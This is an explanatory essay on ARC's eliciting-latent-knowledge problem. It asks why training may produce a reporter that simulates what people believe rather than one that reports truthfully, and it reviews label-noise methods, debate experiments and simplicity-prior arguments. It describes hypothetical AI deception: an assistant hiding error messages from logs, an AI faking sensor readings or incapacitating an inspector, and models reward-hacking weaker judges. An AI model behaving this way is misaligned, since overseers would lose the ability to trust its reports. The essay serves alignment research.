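If training needs fewer labels, developers can accept a higher error rate. With independent errors at a rate ε, the chance that n labels contain none is (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 10,000 labels, this chance is 37% at an error rate of 1 in 10,000, 90% at 1 in 100,000, and 99% at 1 in a million, so the rate has to be well below 1 in 10,000.

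However, some ways of learning faster might favour the simulator. A reporter that shares parameters with the predictor may learn quickly by reusing the predictor's model of people, which is what a human simulator needs. Christiano and colleagues therefore rule out parameter sharing. They also expect that an honest reporter may need a lot of data, because the hardest cases are those where translation is complex compared with the predictor.

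Checking a billion labels with extreme care would cost too much, but developers may only need to re-check the ones that matter most. If a few errors decide which reporter training finds, those errors should have an unusually large influence on the trained reporter's answers in situations where the two reporters disagree. Influence functions, which use gradients of the loss to estimate how much each training example affects a given output, might find them. The developers could then discard these labels or check them more carefully. This only works when a few examples make the difference. It doesn't help if there are no wrong labels, or if they are so common that no single one has much influence.

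### Why ARC treats errors as secondary

Christiano and colleagues give four reasons for setting label errors aside in most of their report:

- There are many plausible ways to reduce the error rate until the training set contains no errors.
- Learning the direct translator reliably seems hard even without errors.
- A method that did learn it reliably from perfect data would probably tolerate some errors as well.
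- It is easier to start with the problem in its error-free form.

The strongest of the four reasons is the one about difficulty. Removing every error still leaves the two reporters tied, so developers need some other way to get the honest one. Christiano and colleagues add that until developers know what that method is, they may not know what kind of data it needs or what would make the data "perfect".

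Their expectation that a good method would tolerate some label errors also seems right, but it may tolerate only a few, because an initial advantage for the honest reporter offsets only a fixed number of errors.

It is harder to assess whether all errors can be removed. Christiano and colleagues say that one error in a billion "does not seem extraordinary" for judgements people are confident about, especially if someone is pointing out how they might be wrong. The majority vote on the CIFAR-10 images was wrong 90 million times as often, though those were cheap labels for tiny pictures. Christiano and colleagues think Yudkowsky is more concerned about data quality than they are, and they see this as a disagreement about which part of the problem to work on first.

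### What statistical methods can correct

Statisticians have studied wrong labels for decades, so one might hope to correct the errors mathematically. For some kinds of error this works. Suppose labellers write "safe" for 20% of the videos in which the diamond is gone and "gone" for 5% of those in which it is safe, and nothing else about a video affects these rates. If the true probability that the diamond is safe, given some input, is s, labellers write "safe" with probability

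s̃ = 0.95s + 0.20(1 − s) = 0.20 + 0.75s.

Given the two error rates, a learner can estimate s̃ from the labels and recover s = (s̃ − 0.20)/0.75. With K possible answers, the error rates form a K-by-K table called the noise transition matrix. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes the matrix's role in building statistically consistent classifiers, which approach the best rule for the true labels as data accumulate.

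Sometimes the learner can estimate the matrix from the noisy labels alone. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) does so by assuming that error rates depend only on the true class and that each label is more common among examples of its own class than among examples of any other. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) shows that when each example has several labels, correlations between them can also help.

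The problem arises when error rates depend on the input, as they do when a display fools people. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) describes this as replacing K² constants with K² functions of inputs that may have 10,000 to a million dimensions. Cheng and colleagues note that these functions are unidentifiable without further assumptions, so even unlimited noisy labels would not determine them.

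If every labeller who watches a video writes "safe", the diamond may be safe and the error rate for that video zero, or the diamond may be gone and the error rate 100%. Both explanations predict the same labels. A learner that always adopts the first becomes a human simulator. To become a direct translator, it would have to adopt the second whenever the predictor's state indicates a theft, and nothing in the labels favours doing so.

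Researchers have therefore added assumptions, most of which fit ordinary mistakes better than they fit the vault:

- *Errors are not too common.* *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) lists a bound on the error rate among the assumptions that existing methods use. A display that fools everybody breaks any such bound.
- *Similar inputs have similar error rates.* Cheng and colleagues build their method on this assumption, and it beat earlier methods on four synthetic and two real datasets. But a real video of the diamond and a good fake look almost the same, while labellers are always right about one and always wrong about the other.
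- *Extra information about reliability is available.* Confidence scores are one example. They help when people know that they are unsure, whereas a labeller fooled by a good fake would report high confidence.
- *The learner can find the part of the input that predicts errors.* *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (2024) proves that the error rates become identifiable if it can. In the vault, that part includes the evidence that the footage is false. The developers wanted an honest reporter precisely because they could not find this evidence themselves.

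These methods are still worth using on errors such as confusing trucks with cars. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* notes that the simpler assumption that error rates depend only on the class has worked in practice, even where the rates may vary between inputs.

Taking a majority vote of several labellers has a similar limit. If three people each make a mistake 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. But if a display fools each of them with probability 90%, again independently, the majority is wrong 97.2% of the time, which is worse than one labeller alone. Adding more voters would push the error rate closer to 100%. Voting improves a label only when each person is more likely than not to be right about that video.

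Christiano and colleagues suggest that people with different blind spots can do better than a simple vote if each person labels the cases that she understands. A locksmith might catch a trick that a camera technician would miss. But the correctly labelled data still won't include any trick that none of them can detect.

### When the developers know what people believe

If labels alone cannot reveal people's errors, developers might supply a model of those errors separately. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out when this succeeds for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models on people's judgements of their behaviour. In RLHF, the learner has to infer what a person wants, not what happened, but the difficulty is the same because the person judges from partial observations while the AI has access to the full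 situation.

One of their examples is an AI assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the log, which is all the user sees. Ordinary RLHF treats the user's feedback as if she had seen everything, so it rewards whatever looks good in the log. If she isn't suspicious enough of a log with no errors, the best policy by this measure is to hide the errors. Lang and colleagues prove a general result for settings where each state always produces the same observation. Suppose the policy that looks best isn't optimal, and the optimal policy doesn't look best. Then the policy that looks best must make people overestimate it more than they would overestimate the optimal policy, or sacrifice real value to stop people underestimating it, or both.

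They then suppose that the developers know exactly what the user believes after each observation. Let G(s) be the value of a sequence of states s, and let B be a matrix whose entry B(s|o) is the probability she gives to s after observing o. She values the observation at

(B·G)(o) = Σₛ B(s|o) G(s),

and her choices between observations reveal the differences between these values. Now add some other function G′ to G. If B·G′ = 0, her feedback doesn't change, so no amount of it can tell G from G + G′. One restriction remains, which is that G′ must be a sum of rewards for individual states, as G is. If Γ is the matrix that turns rewards for states into values for sequences, the functions that satisfy both conditions form the set

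ker B ∩ im Γ,

which Lang and colleagues call the ambiguity. Feedback determines G, up to a constant that makes no difference to behaviour, exactly when this set contains only zero.

In the example with the hidden errors, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant took steps to hide errors, so the user's feedback determines only a weighted average of the values of these two outcomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the user sees a successful log and thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant took those steps. Raising the value of success with them by 9 and lowering the value of success without them by 1 leaves her average unchanged, since 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. A learner with a perfect model of her beliefs could therefore still conclude that she likes it when the assistant hides errors.

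In another of their examples, the assistant can prove that an installation succeeded by printing a long log that the user would rather not read. The only change to G that would leave her feedback the same cannot come from adding up rewards for states, so the ambiguity is zero, and a learner that knows her beliefs can recover what she wants.

Lang and colleagues tested the correction with simulated users in four variants of these examples. Ordinary RLHF found the optimal policy in none of them, while the version given the user's beliefs found it in three. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory had predicted ambiguity there. They also prove that if the ambiguity is zero, sufficiently small errors in B cause only small errors in the inferred G. But someone still has to supply B, and Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't form probabilities over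 complete histories of a complex environment.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace complete histories with a short list of features that a person cares about. Each piece of behaviour has true feature strengths λ, and the person believes it has strengths ε. Her feedback is a weighted sum of the believed strengths. The real value is a sum of the true strengths with the same weights, which the learner has to find.

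Suppose someone judges computer code by four features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One program contains a vulnerability that she misses, so its true features are (1, 0, 0, 1) but she believes they are (0, 0, 0, 1). If she never recognises a vulnerability in any program, her feedback contains no information about how much she dislikes them, and even a positive weight on vulnerabilities would fit it. Adding another program whose vulnerability she does recognise, with believed features (1, 0, 0, 1), solves this. If she scores this program −3 and the first one 2, the learner can infer a weight of −5 for a vulnerability and correct the value of the first program from 2 to −3, even though she never notices her mistake.

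In general, it is enough for the true features of each possible behaviour to be a weighted combination of the features people believe they see in the training examples. This requirement is much weaker than error-free labels, because people can make mistakes as long as they sometimes recognise each kind of problem and the learner knows what they believed.

It does not solve the vault problem, however, because Lang and Forré assume a model that includes λ, the map from what really happened to the features people care about. A developer who had that map for "the diamond is on the pedestal" would already have the essential part of a direct translator. They relax the assumption by proving that the learner can use a different belief model if it can represent everything the true one can and leaves no ambiguity of its own.

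Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from a large AI system. The system's internal representation of the full situation would stand in for the true features. For the believed features, developers might prompt the same system to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier and less capable version of it. Developers would fit the weights to people's feedback using the believed features, then apply those weights to the true ones. This deliberately builds a simulator of human beliefs to interpret the feedback, while a different part of the system evaluates what happened. Lang and Forré have not tested the idea, and they call matching the AI's imitation to people's actual beliefs its most speculative part. The idea also requires a linear map that can translate the AI's representation into human features.

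### Would perfect training guarantee honesty?

A failure is a training bug, rather than something the objective allows, if it could not occur under ideal conditions: the code has no errors, the optimiser always reaches the lowest possible loss, every label is true, and the developers can collect as much data of the same kind as they like.

| Failure | Repair | Can it survive the repair? |
|---|---|---|
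| The reporter memorises its training videos and fails on new ones of the same kind | More data | No |
| The reporter has seen too few examples to learn what "pedestal" means | More data | No |
| Training stops at a reporter that fits the labels badly | A better optimiser | No |
| A script swaps "yes" and "no" in some of the labels | Correct the script | No |
| The reporter answers with what people would believe | All of the above | Yes |

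Overfitting, the failure in the first row, shows why the test has to include plenty of data. On a small dataset, a better optimiser may only memorise more thoroughly. Memorised answers don't carry over to new videos, so an overfitted reporter does worse on held-out videos. With enough data of the same kind, it also no longer has the lowest loss. A human simulator does well on held-out videos and keeps the lowest loss however much data the developers add.

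A perfect optimiser would not break the tie, because the human simulator and the direct translator both have the lowest loss and it could return either. The test therefore shows only that perfect training does not guarantee honesty. A training method with a suitable inductive bias might still produce an honest reporter every time. One could reasonably call the missing guarantee a flaw in the objective, but it is not a fault in the training run.

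The direct translator would have the lower loss if "perfect labels" meant true labels for every possible video, including those that fool everyone who watches them. The human simulator would get those videos wrong. But the labels would have to come from someone who knew more than a person could learn from watching the footage.

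## Better-informed labellers and the simulators that match them

Someone hired by the developer to hack the vault's camera knows more than the footage shows. When the developer asks what happened, that person will say "the diamond is gone", even if the video fools everyone else. The two reporters otherwise have equal loss, but labels like this would give the human simulator a higher loss, because it answers "safe" on those videos and the direct translator does not.

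Christiano and colleagues worked through three ways of getting such labels, each giving the labeller more knowledge than the last. They describe their method as a game between a "builder", who proposes a way of training, and a "breaker", who describes a possible world in which it fails. The breaker only has to show that the failure is possible, not that it is likely.

### Labels from the person who did it

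The builder first has a trusted person operate the vault's machinery and try to fool other people watching. The operator then answers the training questions in place of the observer. She chose her actions to have a particular effect, so she understands that effect better than someone who only sees the result.

Suppose that people could think of 100 software vulnerabilities in the camera. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and bases her plan on number 9. The observer reads the list of actions in her plan, thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera.

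If the observer's three ideas were a random draw from the 100, they would include number 9 only 3% of the time. Over 1,000 such attacks, a reporter that simulated the observer would wrongly answer "safe" about 970 times. At 99% confidence, each of those answers adds about 4.6 nats more loss than the direct translator's, or roughly 4,460 nats in total. The operator's labels therefore rule out the original human simulator.

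But the operator's labels do not rule out a more thorough simulator. The observer could follow the operator's plan if the operator explained it. The breaker therefore describes a reporter that uses only human concepts but reasons with them far better than any observer does. In effect, it checks the list of actions for signs of all 100 vulnerabilities. It finds number 9 and answers "gone", which matches the operator's label.

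Nobody could carry out such reasoning perfectly. For example, if an operator encrypts a message, an equally clever observer would need exponentially long to work out what she wrote. But the reporter only has to do as well as the direct translator. If the predictor correctly forecasts that a hacked camera will show an undisturbed room, it must have identified the vulnerability, and Christiano and colleagues expect that a reporter doing its best with human concepts would identify it too. If the predictor misses the vulnerability, the direct translator also gives the wrong answer. They acknowledge that this step has subtleties. One possible gap is that the predictor might find the vulnerability in a way that human reasoning can't match without much more computation.

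The direct translator and the thorough simulator still differ on attacks that use knowledge people lack. In ARC's example, the AI corrupts the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors, under conditions that look innocuous to anyone who doesn't know the physics. Only the direct translator reports the tampering. No operator could have added this attack to the training data on purpose. An operator who carried it out by accident would have been as surprised as the observer, so a reporter that predicts what the operator would say predicts that she noticed nothing.

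### Labels from people with AI assistants

The builder can respond by helping people understand more. People learn about the world by reading, arguing and running experiments, which Christiano and colleagues call "doing science", and AI assistants might speed this up enough for people to keep pace with the predictor. An assisted operator could then learn about the transistors, use them to attack the camera, and label the result correctly. A reporter limited to what people knew beforehand would get that label wrong.

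The assistants might be untrustworthy. Several proposals try to prevent this, including debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. Roughly, these proposals train AI systems only on tasks that people can split into smaller and smaller parts, until a person can check the smallest directly. Christiano and colleagues see many possible problems with such schemes but assume, for the sake of argument, that the assistants are honest and do as well as they can.

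The breaker answers that this may take too much computing. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its loss, keeps whatever improves the forecasts, whether or not anybody can explain it, whereas science makes changes that people understand. There is no obvious reason why the two should need the same amount of computing to acquire the same knowledge. Christiano and colleagues compare a more powerful version of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does. They find it very plausible that the second would take much more computing to train.

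Cost matters because ARC wants a competitive solution. The honest system should take only a little more computing to train than the same system without any safeguard for honesty, which ARC calls the "unaligned benchmark". It should also run about as fast and do its original job about as well. As a made-up example, if the benchmark costs $100 million to train, ARC could accept a reporter that adds $10 million, but not assistants that cost $1 billion.

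Under that limit, the labels come from the best-informed people the budget allows, and training selects a reporter that simulates those people. It seems to answer every training question correctly. If the vault's AI later exploits something that even those people never learned, the reporter will still report that all is well.

### Labels from people who adopt the best model available

If gradient descent learns more cheaply than science, people might use it to improve their own picture of the world. A speculative proposal called imitative generalization does this in three steps:

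1. Define a space of possible changes to how people model the world.
2. Train a system to predict what forecasts a person, helped by AI, would make after adopting a given change.
3. Search for the change that leads to the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes that people find improbable.

Written as a formula, the search looks for the change z that maximises

ln P(z) + Σᵢ ln P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z),

where P(z) is how plausible people find the change beforehand, xᵢ is what they see in the i-th example, yᵢ is what happens next, and the last probability is the one that they would give to yᵢ after adopting z. A change that describes the transistors correctly would score well, because people who accepted it would forecast the camera's behaviour better. They could then operate the vault with this knowledge and label the videos.

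Christiano and colleagues hope that the search would find the best model available within the computing budget, even if people could not have reached that model through science on the same budget. If so, its labels would expose the simulator that is limited to what people could learn through science.

The formula gives higher scores to models that forecast well and are initially plausible, but neither criterion requires the new model to contain diamonds. The builder hopes that z will add facts about transistors without changing what "diamond" and "robber" mean. In the worst case, the best model discards both concepts. It might also keep the words but change their meanings, which could be worse if nobody noticed. Someone who adopted such a model could forecast the video very well and still be unable to say whether the diamond was in the room.

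The developers then lack labels in exactly the cases where they need them. People can keep labelling with the best model they still understand, but a reporter that simulates people using that model fits those labels. Christiano and colleagues treat this mismatch between ways of describing the world as a crucial part of the problem, and most of the rest of their report is about it.

### A simulator for every labelling process

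A reporter can fit labels from any source by predicting what the labelling process will produce. The proof that a reporter minimises its expected log loss by matching the distribution of the labels did not depend on who the labeller was. If an operator, a team with AI assistants, or a laboratory replaces the observer, a reporter that predicts the new procedure's labels still has the lowest loss. The direct translator can match that loss only if the labels contain no errors that the reporter could predict.

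The Alignment Research Center (ARC) applies this to a popular family of entries in its account of its 2022 contest. Entrants proposed training the reporter on a series of increasingly careful evaluators, H(1), H(2), ..., H(N), hoping it would extrapolate to the truth. ARC objects that the reporter might extrapolate only to H(M), an evaluator more careful than any in the training data but still open to some kinds of deception.

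Developers could respond by telling the reporter which evaluator produced each label. A reporter that always answered like H(M) would then do badly, because it wouldn't reproduce the weaker evaluators' mistakes. To do well, a reporter would have to learn the rule that takes n to H(n), and the developers could then ask it about a very large n. But the simplest way to learn that rule may be to model how the data was produced for each value of n. If the developers could never have produced data for some value, the most likely explanation for seeing that value might be an accident, and the reporter would answer as if one had happened.

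The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* calls this general strategy for the breaker "get what you train for". Whatever loss the builder proposes, the breaker considers a model that produces whatever outputs minimise it. For this reason, ARC suspects that better data alone cannot solve the problem, and that training will also have to account for how a reporter arrives at its answers.

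The mathematics shows that some rule fits the labels best, but not that a reporter can compute that rule efficiently. ARC's full version of the human simulator imitates the limit of a long process in which people use each AI to help train the next. In its account of the contest, ARC concedes that such a simulator might be too slow or too complex, or might answer every question correctly and so do no harm. ARC would want a new argument before relying on either possibility. If better training data did turn out to be enough, ARC thinks the most plausible reason would be that developers had made the loss computationally hard to game, probably by using the AI itself to help compute it.

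### Hidden sensors, later inspections and simulated worlds

So far, all the labels have depended on someone's understanding of the vault's machinery. Developers could also use instruments, such as a scale hidden under the pedestal, and show the readings to the labellers without ever asking the predictor to forecast them. A fake display in front of the camera would then no longer fool the labellers.

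In Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, the surviving reporter predicts the readings of all the sensors, including hidden ones such as a scale, and then works out what a person would infer from them. This need not take much more computation than the original simulation. The AI may notice the scale, or guess where it is from the developers' past behaviour. If the reporter is unsure whether a sensor exists, it can assume that it does and predict its reading. This simulator gives a wrong answer only when tampering fakes the readings of both the scale and the camera.

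Developers could go further and train a model to forecast any sensor's reading from a description of the sensor, then show people forecasts for many sensors that were never installed. But all the training examples would involve real sensors. If a well-informed model can detect that a described sensor does not exist, it may infer that something odd has happened to the dataset and forecast on that basis. Also, if the vault's AI finds and corrupts every sensor it can, it would have corrupted an installed version of this sensor too, so the correct forecast may be a false reading.

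Developers could also wait a month, open the vault and label the old video with what they find. A reporter can fit these labels by predicting what the inspection will find, and as long as inspections reveal the truth, its answers match the direct translator's. The answers differ if the inspection fails to detect the tampering. ARC imagines an army of tiny machines that replace the objects in the room with copies and imitate the result of almost any experiment. If someone broke an egg, the machines would produce the sound of the shell cracking and then the yolk. When the inspection involves sending a person to look, Christiano and colleagues worry most about an AI that incapacitates the visitor and writes the report itself.

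An inspection designed by an AI can itself tamper with the room. A developer might therefore treat a room as suspicious only if a short series of actions can make something look wrong. ARC supposes that an AI can make its tampering take N steps to undo by spending 10N + 100 steps on it. A 200-step attack then takes 10 steps to expose, and the test catches it. But a 2,100-step attack takes 200 steps to expose, as many as it takes to carry out the smaller attack, so the room with the worst tampering could look the safest by this test.

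In a simulated world, the labels could come from the program's own record of where the diamond is, rather than from human beliefs. A reporter that imitated people would then no longer tie for the lowest loss on the simulated examples, because it would answer wrongly wherever people would be fooled. The Alignment Research Center doubts that developers can build a wide enough range of sufficiently realistic simulations. It also worries that a reporter trained on both simulated and real data might translate directly in the simulations but not in the real world.

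ARC does not predict that any of these failures will happen. In discussing sensors, it says only that the failures are possible and grants that the hopes behind using sensors may hold in practice.

### How much weight the budget carries

The case against using AI assistants to help labellers depends heavily on the limit on cost. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects that people could eventually understand the facts they are missing, given enough time or help. Developers willing to spend many times more could therefore avoid the counterexample as stated, although others might then appear. ARC sets the limit because it fears that if a safe system costs much more, somebody will build an unsafe one instead. This concern about competition would be somewhat weaker if all developers had to pay for the same precautions.

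The breaker also hasn't proved that science is less efficient than gradient descent. Christiano and colleagues concede that a builder might show that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can, which would defeat the counterexample. But they do not see how to show this, or how to refute a breaker who simply answered "no" whenever the builder asked whether people could learn some particular fact. Under the rules of their game, the doubt counts against the builder. Someone estimating how likely the failure is would have no reason to adopt that rule.

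The counterexample requires more than a general gap in understanding, because people who cannot explain how a protein folds can still tell whether a diamond is missing. The AI has to exploit the knowledge they lack without leaving any trace they could recognise with all their assistants and instruments. ARC builds this into its hard cases by assuming that some undetectable tampering has nothing recognisably in common with the detectable kind. This is possible, but each such assumption narrows the case. Every improvement in labelling also reduces the number of situations in which the surviving simulator answers wrongly, even if none of these improvements produces a direct translator.

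Better oversight may therefore be enough in practice. Christiano and colleagues write that people who are optimistic about alignment hope for a version of this, in which developers train only systems weak enough for debate and similar methods to supervise, and those systems help solve the problem before anyone builds stronger ones. ARC would rather not depend on this, especially if AI progress is fast or the response to it is uncoordinated.

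### What assisted labelling achieves so far

Recent experiments show that debate can improve people's judgements, though they remain far less accurate than ARC's argument assumes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The experimenters arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the subject. For comparison, other judges had a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements.

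| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The changes for the single adviser and for Claude Sonnet 4 were not statistically significant at the 5% level. Even after a debate, individual people were wrong more than 40% of the time, where guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. Highly confident judgements were more reliable, which is encouraging for developers who plan to keep only those. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar contrast for claims about COVID-19. Debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9%, and a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. However, AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people were more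 accurate with debate than the human judges were (78.5% against 70.1%).

According to Carro and colleagues, earlier experiments found that debate helped when the debaters could read a text the judge could not see, but did not consistently beat judges answering alone when the debaters lacked this advantage. The vault is closer to the first case, since the AI systems would know things about the room that the judge does not.

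Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied what happens when a model trains against an assisted judge. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward. Their model solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was right. When the judge saw only the solution, the share of correct answers soon fell while rewards kept rising, because the model was learning what the judge would accept. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that earned more when the judge rejected the solution, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

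Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. This gain required a limit on the length of the critic's arguments. Without one, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge tended to favour length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to this kind of exploitation unless developers restrict the players.

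Such gains may also shrink as the overseen systems become more capable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study by Engels and colleagues that compared four oversight games and measured the skill gap between overseer and AI with Elo ratings, as in chess. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but the success rate of every game fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

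## Which of two tied reporters training is likely to find

A reporter that simulates the labellers can tie with the direct translator however well informed the labellers are. Which of the two training finds then depends on inductive bias. One way to reason about this bias is by description length, the number of bits needed to specify a model. Under a simplicity prior, a model that takes K bits starts with a probability roughly proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, so each bit saved doubles its odds. If two reporters fit every label equally well, the labels don't change these odds, and the shorter reporter remains more probable.

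### A dictionary or a model of human reasoning

At first sight, the translator looks shorter. It has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor's state, for example which internal values mean that a diamond is on the pedestal. The human simulator has to specify the concepts and how people think they are related, for example that thieves take diamonds and cameras usually show what is in front of them. Christiano and colleagues point out that it also needs a procedure for turning footage into beliefs.

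The gap widens if the developers train a separate reporter for each question. A translator that reports only whether the diamond is on the pedestal needs a few dictionary entries, but a simulator answering the same question still needs nearly the whole human model, because a person might draw on anything she knows about cameras, thieves and vaults.

In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), Christiano gave a reason to doubt that honest reporting is the natural thing to learn. Predicting how a person would answer is also natural, especially for an AI whose main task already requires predicting people.

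### Reusing the predictor's model of people

An AI that trades shares has to predict what executives and investors will do, so it already contains a model of how people think. A human simulator built on top of it can reuse that model, and only has to learn where the predictor represents the answer a labeller would give and repeat that answer. The translator still has to learn what human words correspond to in the predictor's state.

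In Christiano's invented example, the world model takes N bits, where N might be a trillion, the simulator adds 1,000 bits, and the translator adds 10,000. Both reporters need the world model, so its bits cancel out, and the 9,000-bit difference gives the simulator odds of 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ to 1. No number of correct labels that an ordinary observer could have given would use up this advantage, whereas wrong labels would eventually use up an equal advantage for the translator.

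Reuse may also help the translator, however. Evan Hubinger's *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), which came out of joint work with Christiano, compares two models that share a world model W and a procedure for deducing statements from it. They differ only in the last step. An honest function f₊ converts deduced statements into ordinary language. A mimicking function f₋ looks for a deduced statement of the form "the human answers a to question q" and outputs a. To f₋, the question is just a string of characters to look up. Since both models contain W, the comparison is between

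K(f₊ | W) and K(f₋ | W),

the number of extra bits each function needs once W is available.

A world model that includes people also includes a lot of information about language, because people use language. Hubinger thought it very plausible that f₊ could reuse enough of this information to catch up with f₋, but it might not in at least two cases. If W represents people as networks of neurons, there may be no easy place to look up what "diamond" means. If W instead represents people's reasoning in words, including their biases, the shortest way to reuse it might copy the mistakes along with the meanings, and f₊ would then give the same wrong answers as f₋.

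The simulator can reuse the model of a person more easily than the translator can, because it needs only the model's output. The translator has to take the model apart, keeping what the person means and discarding what she wrongly believes.

### Two heads on one world model

In 2021, Christiano proposed a training method meant to offset the extra bits needed to specify the translator. A dictionary of human language and a model of the people who speak it contain much of the same information, but an ordinary simplicity prior penalizes the honest model for both. He wanted to specify the language first and then use it to narrow down the model of people.

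The network has one world model and two output heads. One head is supposed to answer honestly and the other to predict human answers. The prior generates the whole network in two stages:

1. Choose both heads and half of the world model, leaving out how people answer questions.
2. Fill in the rest of the world model at random, and keep the result only if the two heads agree on a set of carefully checked questions.

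If a fraction q of the random completions pass the test in the second stage, discarding the others makes each survivor 1/q times as probable. This saves log₂(1/q) bits. Very few randomly generated "people" would happen to speak English correctly. Christiano supposed that the fraction is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, the same as the chance of getting the right translator at random, so the saving is 10,000 bits. Since the two heads together cost 11,000 bits, the total is

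(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000.

The human simulator on its own also has a complexity of N + 1,000, so the method has removed the simulator's advantage and left the two reporters tied. Christiano did not think it could do more. The second stage could always produce agreement by making one head a copy of the other, so the saving can't exceed roughly the complexity of the honest head.

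To give the honest head an advantage, Christiano added a second labelling process, in which people use more evidence and AI assistance to catch some of the mistakes an ordinary labeller makes. The two heads must agree on a small dataset that both processes label correctly. The head that gives the final answers must also fit a larger dataset, which includes some of the ordinary labeller's mistakes, corrected. This rules out a simulator of the ordinary labeller as the answering head. Suppose that a simulator of the careful process takes 2,000 bits. The possible pairs then cost:

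| Answering head | Other head | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| Translator | Ordinary simulator | N + 1,000 |
| Translator | Careful simulator | N + 2,000 |
| Careful simulator | Translator | N + 2,000 |
| Careful simulator | Careful simulator | N + 2,000 |
| Translator | Translator | N + 10,000 |

Two identical heads always agree, so the last two pairs need bits for only one head and save none in the second stage. A sixth pair, in which a careful simulator gives the answers and an ordinary simulator is the other head, takes at least 2,000 bits for the heads. It ranks below the first row as long as agreement between the two simulators saves less than 1,000 bits.

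The honest pair has a 1,000-bit advantage under these assumptions, but several of them could fail. One is that the careful process takes more bits to simulate than the ordinary one. Christiano hoped the AI assistants would ensure this, since a model can't easily simulate assistants as large as itself. But the ordinary simulator might need equally complicated shortcuts to run efficiently, and then the difference could disappear. Another assumption is that the careful labels contain no errors the model can predict.

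### How a simulator could claim the same savings

Under the two-stage prior, any model, honest or not, can use a few bits in the first stage to specify a test that the second stage must pass. The more rarely random completions pass the test, the more bits the model saves. Hubinger looked for tests that would help a simulator.

One candidate is logical consistency. A simulator could leave its whole world model to the second stage and require only that it not contradict itself. Since most random world models would fail this test, it could save many bits. The translator could apply the same test alongside the agreement between heads, but the two savings may overlap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that consistency saves 3,000 bits and agreement saves 10,000, but 2,000 of these are the same bits because a consistent world model already settles part of how people use language. The translator then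 saves 11,000 bits and needs N bits, while the simulator needs N + 1,000 − 3,000 = N − 2,000, so the translator is behind again even though it uses both tests.

Another candidate is a test that the world model can predict one part of each training input from the rest. Very few world models would pass, and those that did would probably contain accurate models of people, so agreement between the heads would save almost nothing more. Hubinger traced this problem to the use of the training data in the prior, and considered running the tests on all possible inputs instead.

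But people cannot answer every possible question, so the agreement test needs an exception for questions beyond their understanding. A world model can exploit this exception by containing people who understand nothing, which Hubinger called "humans with rocks for brains". Every question is then beyond them, so the heads never have to agree. A world model can also save bits by containing people who never enter situations in which their behaviour would be complicated to describe. Hubinger's example was a person who has lived for a million years. If the simulated people always choose not to live that long, the model doesn't have to specify what such a person would say.

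Hubinger considered the rocks problem basically fatal to the repaired method, and thought the use of training data was probably the most serious problem with the original. One possible fix was to require agreement only on basic facts about the world, if someone can say which facts are basic without referring to a model of people. Another weakness of the arithmetic is that it assumes dividing the world model between the two stages takes no bits. Under some priors over network weights, including the simple one Christiano used, spreading information evenly between the stages takes fewer bits, which changes the totals.

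### A simulator with its own model of people

If reuse gives the simulator its advantage, developers might try to prevent the reporter from using the predictor's model of people. Christiano and colleagues expect this would not be enough, because a reporter could contain its own model of human reasoning and might still be shorter than the translator. They therefore leave reuse out of their main argument, so it also applies to a predictor that has never modelled a person.

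The human model does not get longer when developers train a larger predictor. The simulator needs only that model, a way of reasoning with it, and the predictor's forecast video. The predictor has to turn its internal concepts into pixels to produce that video, however strange those concepts are, so the simulator can start from the pixels.

The translator has to start from the predictor's internal concepts. Suppose someone asks how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents solid objects, the translator can define a person by shape and movement. If it represents molecules, the translator must also define which arrangements of molecules make up a solid object. A predictor that represents atoms or fields could require further layers of definition. Christiano and colleagues see no obvious upper bound on how long the translator could become, even for this one question. The simulator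 stays the same length, so at some point it is the shorter of the two.

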